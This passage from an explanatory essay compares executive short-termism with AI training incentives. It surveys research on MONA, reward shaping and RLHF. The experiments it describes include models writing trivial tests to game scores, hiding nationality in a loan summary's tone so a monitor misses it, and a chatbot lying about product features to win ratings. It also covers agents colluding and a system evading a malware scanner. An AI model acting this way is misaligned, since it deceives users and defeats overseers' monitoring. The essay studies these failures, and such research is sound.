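A system can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. It could also set up a hack by accident if the first step happens to score well for other reasons, and the theorem does not rule this out.

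Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval perfectly forecasts later rewards, a result close to Ngo's equivalence. But if those rewards are faulty, a perfect forecast of them will reinforce the same hacks as ordinary reinforcement learning. Myopic training alone therefore gives no protection. The overseer must also approve of plans because they seem good, rather than because it predicts they will score well.

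### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. In the two that used language models, both methods used the same scores, but only ordinary training let the reward for the second step reinforce the first.

In the first setting, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the program. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers first told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it much.

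With ordinary training, the system learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. By about 500 training steps, it often repeated a single test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, every test used the numbers one to five, already in order, and the program returned the list unchanged. The scores were high, but the programs did badly on tests that the researchers had kept back. MONA produced lower scores but better programs. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

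In the second setting, the system summarised each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the rewarded decision in 70% of cases and nationality pointed to it in all of them. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other earned −1, so a system that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

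Systems with ordinary training scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. They conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these systems' performance fell sharply. MONA systems scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their performance.

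The monitor may not have taught the system to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the monitor's sign by mistake and so rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the system still conveyed nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reward from a later step can produce a hidden code, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes one.

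In the third setting, a simple program pushed boxes into a hole on a small grid. It earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the task as soon as it detected a box going in, but the program could block the camera with one box and then push in both. It learned to do this with a long horizon, but with MONA it pushed in one box, as intended. MONA also corrected a program that had started out blocking the camera every time.

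The approval in this setting came from a policy that already performed the task properly, so the overseer in effect knew the right answer. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the program needed a horizon of more than one step to perform well. But even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the task and too short for the hack. A real developer would not know in advance how many steps a hack takes, so they could not be sure of choosing such a horizon.

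The experiments show that the method can work where a hack needs at least two steps and the overseer's scores are adequate. The researchers chose settings with a known hack, and the language models took only two steps. In another setting, two systems bid against each other in auctions. The result was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce the stable collusion the researchers had expected.

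### When the score looks at results again

Another test in the loan setting examined what happens when approval depends on outcomes. The researchers gave the summary to a separate copy of the model, which they did not train, and let that copy make the loan decision. They used the reward for this decision, rather than a model's judgment of the summary, as the approval. Training was still myopic, and the system could gain nothing from its own later decision. Even so, it learned to convey nationality through tone, because the other copy responded to the tone.

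This result supports Ngo's argument that myopic training does little if the score already contains the consequences. It also supports Shah's view that the kind of approval matters, because the same training avoided the hack when the approval came from judging the summary itself.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of approvals between these two. The safest is for overseers to ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but this excludes any plan they could not carry out. They can approve more plans if they judge how useful the action would be to the system, without watching what it does next. At the other extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and scores every step by it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning. The recommender that retrains on whole sessions comes close to this.

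A prediction market, where people bet on how a task will turn out, lies between the extremes. As an overseer, it can draw on knowledge that no single person has. But in the loan setting, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The market would then approve the summary even though nobody had decided that the hidden code was acceptable. A share price used as an overseer has the same weakness, because investors forecast the cash a company will pay out and need not approve of how it earns it.

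Keeping outcomes out of the score also has drawbacks. AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled expert players and later proved brilliant. Training with MONA would probably not have produced such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, whose mistakes people could still usually find and correct. They proposed it for much more capable systems.

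The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. The programming system could have read its tests and written a program that listed the expected answers, and a chatbot can flatter its user in one reply. Liang and colleagues have proposed reducing flattery by showing overseers a simulation of a reply's consequences, which is the kind of information that let the loan system cheat. Looking at consequences can therefore help an overseer judge a single action, but it can also make hacks over several steps possible again.

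### Paying for the level or for the change

So far, each score has reinforced only the action it belongs to. Many training procedures instead add up the scores from every step of a task. A forecast that works well for choosing the next action can then be a very bad reward, because the system collects it again at every step.

Suppose an overseer gives a system a score of 0.9 at each step where its task is nearly complete, because success is then likely, and a score of 1 when it finishes. After finishing, the system starts a new task and scores 0 for 18 steps, until that task is nearly complete too. Over twenty steps, a system that keeps its task nearly complete scores 0.9 every time, for a total of 18. One that finishes scores 0.9 once and 1 once, for a total of 1.9. If training adds up the scores, the system does best by never finishing.

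The problem disappears if training pays for changes in the score and pays separately for finishing. Staying where it is then earns the system nothing. Finishing earns 1, the fall in the score as the next task begins costs 0.9, and the later rise brings the 0.9 back:

| Total over twenty steps | Stay in the promising state | Finish and start again |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the level of the score | 18 | 1.9 |
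| Paid by the change, plus 1 for finishing | 0 | 1 |

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the general method in 1999. It is called potential-based shaping, and it adds the following amount to the true reward at each step:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For each action, the overseer pays the system an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ (phi) is the score of a situation, s and s′ are the situations before and after the action, and γ is the discount factor. Over a task of T steps, the discounted sum of these payments is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the scores in between cancel. If the score is zero once the task has ended, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and nothing the system does can alter it. The extra payments can speed up learning by showing which steps make progress, but they do not change which policy is best, even if the overseer's scores are wrong.

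Similarly, a shareholder's return each year is the dividend plus the change in the share price, not the whole price.

The method works only if training penalizes drops in the score as well as rewarding rises. Otherwise a system can move back and forth and collect the same reward repeatedly. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a program learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for moving closer to its goal. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances without arriving. Training must also keep the true reward. If it rewarded only changes in the score, the total would depend on the last score, and the system could gain by impressing the overseer at the end instead of finishing the work.

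Farquhar and colleagues describe approval in MONA as an estimate of how much an action improves future prospects, but in their proofs and grid experiment they calculate it from the level of those prospects after the action. The same action comes out best either way, because the two measures differ by the value of the current situation, which is the same for every action available there. The difference would matter if training added up approval over several steps, but their formula for longer horizons adds approval only once, at the end.

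### A small mistake with a large effect

It might seem that a reward has to consist mostly of forecasts before a system stops finishing its tasks. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that even a small portion can be enough. They consider a score that mixes the true reward r with the value V, meaning the future reward to expect from a situation under the best policy:

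score = (1 − β)r + βV

β (beta) is the proportion of value in the mixture. The example has three situations. In the ordinary one, the system gets no reward and usually waits a long time for an opportunity. The opportunity leads to a stepping stone, where each step gives a reward of −1. From there the system can either stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the ordinary situation.

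Suppose that the goal pays 100 and that the whole cycle takes twenty steps on average, eighteen of them in the ordinary situation. A system that keeps going for the goal earns 100 − 1 every twenty steps, or 4.95 a step. Measured from the ordinary situation, the stepping stone has a value of 89.1, because the goal is only one move away. A score that contains just 10% value gives these results:

| | Ordinary situation | Stepping stone | Goal |
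|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Value | 0 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Score with β = 0.1 | 0 | 8.0 | 99.5 |

Going for the goal brings an average score of (8.0 + 99.5)/20, or 5.4 a step, while staying on the stepping stone brings 8.0. The system that maximises the score therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 a step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, a β of about 0.07 is enough to cause this. Under the theorem, the same thing happens however small the portion of value is, if the goal's reward is large enough and opportunities are rare enough.

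Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their example. They expect similar problems wherever a system can rarely return to the most rewarding situations but can easily stay in promising ones that give little or no reward. Real learned rewards are also unlikely to meet their strict definition of the mixture.

Such mixtures can arise by accident, because developers often infer a reward from people's choices between short recordings of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people prefer the recording that contains more reward. But somebody comparing two chess positions will prefer the one more likely to lead to a win, even though nobody has won yet. Marklund and colleagues show that if people judge single steps by where they lead, and their choices link every situation, the usual method learns the value and treats it as the reward. With longer recordings, it learns a mixture of the two.

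A reward learned from people seems to have stood for future progress in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained programs to play Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the program moved up the ladder, and the program stayed at the top instead of going on to the key. The harm was trivial, but Marklund and colleagues describe how a more serious case might arise. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder could learn that short periods without the compulsion are a sign of progress. It might then prompt one short period after another and never help the patient attempt a longer one, because it would earn no further score from a cured patient.

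Rewarding the change in value also works in the three-situation example. Staying on the stepping stone gives a reward of −1 per step and no change in value, while the best policy earns 4.95 per step. Relative to the best policy, staying therefore scores −5.95 and moving on scores 0. Reinforcement learning researchers call this comparison with the best available action the advantage, and Knox and colleagues noted in 2024 that using it as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

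But Knox and colleagues also found that systems often performed poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. An error in Φ cancels out when the system returns to the same situation, because the rewards based on Φ are differences between scores, but an error in a directly learned advantage may not. If the estimate for staying on the stepping stone is too high by 6, staying scores 0.05 instead of −5.95, and the system again does best by never moving on.

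## How far does the comparison between managers and AI systems hold?

Like a manager who is about to sell shares, an AI system in training may depend on somebody's guess about results that have not arrived. The economists' argument about short-termism applies to the system if three conditions hold:

1. The overseer gives a score now, and the score stands for later results.
2. The system gains from the score rather than from the later results.
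3. The system knows or does things that the overseer cannot see.

Training will then favour whatever raises the score, even at the expense of the later results. The parts correspond roughly as follows:

| In a company | In AI training | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | AI system | Pay appeals to aims the manager already has, while training can change the system's aims |
| Investors | Overseer | Investors lose money when they are wrong |
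| Share price | Present score | The price values a whole company, while the score usually covers one answer or action |
| Vesting date | The moment when training uses the score | The manager knows the date and can plan for it, while the system may not know when training uses the score |
| Reported earnings | The answer or early result that the overseer examines | The overseer can ask for more evidence at any time |
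| Hidden investment | Useful work that the overseer does not notice, such as checking for a rare fault | The developer can look for it later with further tests |

### Scores that contain a forecast

Many scores contain no forecast. When a system solves a mathematics problem with a known answer, the overseer can score the result itself. Training can still go wrong in ways other than short-termism, for example if the system finds a way to read the answer.

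Forecasts become necessary when results come too late to train on. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might pretend to share their developers' aims, Joe Carlsmith considers a company that wants a system to maximise the company's profit over the next year. Training takes many rounds of trial and adjustment, and even a hundred rounds of a year each would take a century, however many copies ran at once. The company can instead score the system's actions this week by how much they seem likely to add to later profit.

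Ordinary ratings can contain a forecast too. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate replies and training reinforces the kind they prefer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the value of advice depends on what the user does with it afterwards. Someone who rates shopping advice before the purchase arrives is guessing how it will turn out.

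### Does the system want its score?

Executives want the money their shares will bring. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that a trained system need not want its reward in this way. His example is a system whose trainer presses a button whenever the system puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The system may later work out what the button does and still not try to press it, because training never strengthened any thoughts about the button.

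Turner argues that training need not produce a system that wants reward, even though it selects for systems that get a lot of it. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish being in the bin. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their main aim.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that wanting to score well may come to dominate an AI system's other aims. That aim is simple and works on every task, so training on thousands of different tasks can keep reinforcing it, whereas wanting rubbish in bins works on only one. Turner accepts that varied training could strengthen thoughts about reward, but he expects other aims to form first and remain stronger.

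The comparison with managers does not depend on whether an AI system wants high ratings. If confident mistakes earn higher ratings, training strengthens whatever produces those mistakes, even if the system has merely picked up a confident manner. A system can therefore "gain" from its score in a weaker sense than a manager does, without wanting anything.

An AI system's goals matter more once the scoring stops. A manager who has sold every share has nothing more to gain from the price, but a trained habit can continue after scoring stops and spread to other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on immediate ratings of shopping advice, then tested it on unrelated subjects. Its score for protecting privacy fell from 0.62 to 0.58, and its average for avoiding false statements fell from 0.44 to 0.43. These changes are small, but they appeared on subjects the training had not covered.

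Carlsmith also suggests that the system might come to pursue the distant result itself. If a supervisor judges long-term value well and resists manipulation, an employee can do as well by working for long-term profit as by focusing on the supervisor. The manager who plans to retire next month but still takes every worthwhile project is in a similar position.

But an overseer who forecasts a plan's results knows less than one who waits for them. The overseer may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will harm other people along the way. A system that aims to avoid such harm and one that does not could then earn the same score, and training could produce either. Owners who design a manager's pay badly get the wrong decisions until the contract ends, whereas a developer who scores a system badly may give it the wrong long-term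 aim.

### What the overseer cannot see

An overseer who could see and value all of an AI system's work would remove the problem, as such investors would in Stein's model.

People often cannot tell whether a language model's answer is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the correctness of a model's work. Even before the researchers trained the model on approval, these people misjudged 42.9% of its answers to questions and 31.3% of its computer programs. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the chatbot could see a table of product features that the shopper could not. The researchers designed this gap, but it resembles ordinary use, since people usually ask for advice about things they do not know.

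However, these experiments involve hidden facts rather than hidden investment, so they are more useful for studying deception than neglect of the future. Hidden investment requires giving something up now for a later benefit, while a system usually gives up nothing by making a false statement about a television.

### Neglect of benefits that nobody sees

If the comparison holds, we should expect an AI system to neglect useful work that its overseer does not notice. For example, a programming system might leave out an explanation that would help someone repair the program next year.

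The programming experiment by Farquhar and colleagues comes close to testing this, because nobody scored whether the system's tests covered the whole problem. Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores, but only ordinary training led to trivial tests. The overseer's inattention to coverage was therefore not enough to make the system neglect it. The system neglected coverage when easier tests would raise the program's later score, much as Stein's manager cuts hidden investment to raise reported earnings.

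Researchers have also placed language models in executives' roles. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models as financial assistants at a fictional manufacturer with $85 million in revenue. Each model read a document containing an ambiguous warning. In one document, safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the official reporting threshold. Some prompts also included a main objective of maximising profitability and an instruction neither to escalate routine matters nor to miss serious risks.

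Across 3,600 trials, adding the profit objective raised the proportion of assessments that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. The proportion that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models still mentioned the risk in almost every case, but their financial arguments shifted towards dismissing it. Without the profit objective, 56% of their written reasoning included a financial argument for escalating, such as that legal liability would cost more than an investigation. With it, this fell to 46%, while financial arguments for dismissing the risk rose from 24% to 36%.

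Dismissing the risk looks like short-termism, because an investigation costs money now and may prevent a larger loss later. But the prompt did not mention a share price or a deadline, and a far-sighted company could also want to maximise profit. The documents were ones on which competent reviewers could disagree, so the results show a change in judgement rather than an increase in mistakes. Two models became more than 15 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk, while three hardly changed.

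A second experiment tested other objectives on four of the models, without the warning about needless escalation. Dismissals rose by 8.3 points when the objective was profit and by 9.7 when it was growth or efficiency. Safety alone made almost no difference. According to So, this shows that the direction of the objective matters. However, "sound business judgment" raised dismissals by 7.2 points, and profit combined with safety raised them by 6.4, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. The models may have been imitating how managers usually talk rather than working out what would make the most money.

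So's experiment changed only the models' instructions and did not train them on any score. It therefore shows that a business role can change a model's judgement, but it does not test whether scoring a system in the present teaches it to neglect the future.

A system may also neglect the future because it plans badly. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models had to raise money and keep a company alive over a long period. The company survived to the end in only 16% of the models' attempts, and five of the eleven models never succeeded. Human experts always succeeded and scored $152.2 million, compared with $78.8 million for the best model. A model that runs out of cash in year three may have had every incentive to reach year ten, whereas Stein's managers knowingly give up future value.

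### Too much of whatever looks far-sighted

Bebchuk and Stole's model suggests the opposite danger when the overseer can see how much effort goes into the future but cannot judge its quality. An AI system scored on foresight might add a long list of risks and contingency plans to every plan, whether or not anyone needs them.

In the earlier factory example, the managers of weak companies also cared about their company's eventual value, so they did not copy the strong companies. A manager of a weak company who cared only about the current price would copy them, since this would raise the price from 10 to 35. Investors could then no longer use factory size to tell strong companies from weak ones.

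If training scores an AI system only in the present, the system is more like this second manager. It has no stake in how the plan turns out, and it can write a longer list of risks with almost no effort. We should therefore expect both good and bad plans to acquire the features that overseers associate with foresight, until overseers learn to ignore those features.

The evidence for this is indirect. Wen and colleagues found that training on approval made wrong answers more convincing, so people accepted more of them as correct. The game-playing program that stayed at the top of the ladder also produced a sign of progress without making real progress. But people didn't score long-term plans in either experiment. A direct test would be to train a system on such scores and count how many of the precautions it adds are worth taking.

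### Work on the scorer's beliefs

Managers can also raise a share price by changing what investors believe, and the AI experiments provide their strongest evidence for this part of the comparison. After Wen and colleagues trained their model on approval for its answers to questions, people's error rate in judging those answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. For computer programs, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model won more approval without necessarily becoming more correct. When the researchers trained it with a more accurate score, its answers became more correct.

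Liang and colleagues measured the harm by its effect on purchase decisions. Their chatbots advised shoppers who needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Buying a product without the feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying 1,000 when 800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

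A larger language model played the shoppers during training. It rated one version of the chatbot immediately after the conversation and another after seeing a simulation of what happened next. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

The researchers then tested the two versions on 200 people:

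| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Proportion of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally at first, although one gave much worse advice. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating was not significantly related to the value of the decision. In Stein's model, by contrast, investors know that managers inflate earnings and correct for it. Each participant used only one of the chatbots, in a single scenario, and had no record of its earlier advice. Investors can compare a company's promises with its results year after year, and users of a real chatbot might also learn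 to distrust it.

Stein's managers keep inflating earnings partly because stopping would make the company look weak. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026), in *On humans and AI*, gave people and language models a similar dilemma by having them play a chief financial officer whose company had been publishing biased figures. Investors knew about the bias and corrected for it, so switching to honest figures might mislead them for a while.

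The language models preferred truthful reporting more strongly than the people did. They also followed ethical guidance from the institution more consistently, while pressure from management made people more indecisive. This counts against the idea that a language model in an executive's position will manipulate figures as readily as a person. But the models had nothing to gain from the share price, and the experiment presented the choice as an ethical problem. The warning in So's documents was one detail of a routine report, which may be why some models were easier to influence there.

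The result also differs when models act over a longer period. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), researchers at Harvard Business School told AI agents to run a simulated vending machine business and maximise its profit for a year. The agents engaged in wide-ranging misconduct, including lying, concealment and collusion. They were pursuing the year's actual profit rather than a forecast of it. A system given a longer horizon may therefore become more patient and still act dishonestly.

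### Should the score wait for results?

Reformers of executive pay want boards to wait for results before paying executives. Liang and colleagues similarly recommend showing overseers an answer's consequences before they score it. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting actual outcomes influence approval can bring back the reward hacking that MONA prevents.

Liang and colleagues propose a method that avoids most of the wait. A language model simulates what the user will do and how it will turn out, and the overseer then scores the advice. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. A shopper who hears the truth buys nothing and rates the chatbot 3. A shopper who hears a lie rates it 5 at once, then 1 after discovering the truth. The lie therefore scores 2 points higher than the truth in immediate ratings and 2 points lower in later ones.

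The simulation does not have to be perfect. If it wrongly finds the television suitable 10% of the time, the lie earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.4, which is still less than 3. The chatbot cannot raise this average by sounding more persuasive, because the simulator bases the outcome on the product, not the chatbot's claims. But the chatbot could still learn which products the simulator overrates and recommend those.

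In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, looking at results had the opposite effect. It taught the system to convey an applicant's nationality through tone, although the system was supposed to ignore it. The two cases compare as follows:

| What the overseer scores | False claim about a television | Nationality hidden in a loan summary |
|---|---|---|
| How good the work looks at the time | Training encourages it | Training does not encourage it |
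| What happens afterwards | Training discourages it | Training encourages it |

Whether to wait for the result depends on whether it is a better measure than the early judgement. In the television example it is, because the result is a good measure of what the shopper wants and the early judgement is wrong. The early judgement is better in the loan example, since it follows the intended rule and the result rewards breaking it.

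The same is true of executive pay. If a company cuts staff training to make this year's profit look good, a later share price can expose the damage. It would not have exposed the price-fixing at Sotheby's while it stayed secret, because the extra revenue was real. An executive whose pay depended on the share price ten years later would have had more reason to keep the secret.

The proposals also address different kinds of deception. The shopping chatbot can deceive the user in a single conversation, while MONA targets plans that take several steps. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using other methods against deception within a single step. They see one advantage in simulating the system's later actions instead of using real outcomes, because the system can't learn to exploit features of the world that the simulator leaves out.

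Waiting for results causes different problems in the two settings. A company may have to pay an executive more to accept years of risk. An AI system in training needs no such compensation, but waiting delays its developer, and a simulation avoids that delay only by relying on another forecast. A table of product features can settle whether a television has 8K resolution, but a simulation of a ten-year research programme would depend on much of the same guesswork the overseer was already doing. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

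### Many investors and one overseer

Investors who overpay for a share lose money, so they have a reason to look for exaggeration. They can also profit from each other's mistakes. An investor who thinks a company's shares are worth only 80 when they are priced at 100 can borrow and sell many of them, which pushes the price down. A rater who disagrees with nine colleagues has much less influence. If nine raters score an answer 5 and the tenth scores it 1, the average is still 4.6, even if the tenth has found a serious mistake.

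Money at stake should therefore make a score harder to manipulate, but it does not reveal hidden investment. An overseer could pay forecasters for accuracy or set up a prediction market, but would then have to make sure the forecasters reported everything that mattered. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is itself a principal-agent problem, like the one owners have with managers.

Asking one language model to simulate many judges is a poor substitute for a market. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had a model predict 6,075 survey answers from finance chiefs about how optimistic they were about the economy. Within a given quarter, the predictions varied only 26% as much as the real answers for people with no earlier answers on record, but 90% as much when the model was given a person's earlier answers. The study didn't test the scoring of AI systems, but it suggests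 that simulated judges will agree too much unless each has different information.

A single overseer has other advantages. Investors see only one history of each company, so they cannot find out what would have happened if the manager had cut less. A developer can run the same task hundreds of times and change one detail, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality. The developer can also examine a few tasks much more thoroughly than the rest and set a penalty larger than the gain from neglect, whereas a clawback recovers only an executive's excess pay. If skipping a check raises the score by 1 on every task, auditing one task in twenty and deducting 30 for each skipped check lowers the average score by 1.5, which more than removes the gain. This works as long as the audit detects the neglect and the system cannot tell which tasks will be audited.

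Redwood Research describes a more unusual test, in which the developer gives a system control over its own training on an isolated computer and honestly explains the situation. A system that mainly pursues reward should set its reward to the maximum, while Turner's rubbish collector should have no reason to. The test may fail if the system doesn't believe the developer.

These tests also become less useful if the developer trains on their results. If training penalises a system for taking the reward, the system may learn to distrust the offer instead of losing interest in reward. Training might also produce a system whose goal is to stay in use and which will give up reward to do so, like a manager who cares more about keeping the job than about this year's bonus. Redwood Research recommends keeping some high-quality checks out of training, but notes that competition may push developers to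 train against any warning sign that delays a release.

The greatest difference may be how much the system understands. Managers know more than investors about their own companies, but an experienced investor could usually follow an honest explanation. An AI system might make plans that no overseer can follow even with an explanation. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a system that uses a computer to earn profit and discovers that it can send ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A simple scanner detects the malicious code. If the developer uses the scanner's warnings in ordinary training, a capable system might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

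As this gap grows, more of the system's useful work becomes hidden investment, because the overseer cannot recognise its value, and more of its harmful work is hidden too. An investor who does not understand a business can buy shares in another instead. An overseer can likewise give low scores to plans that nobody understands, but training will then discourage good plans along with bad ones.
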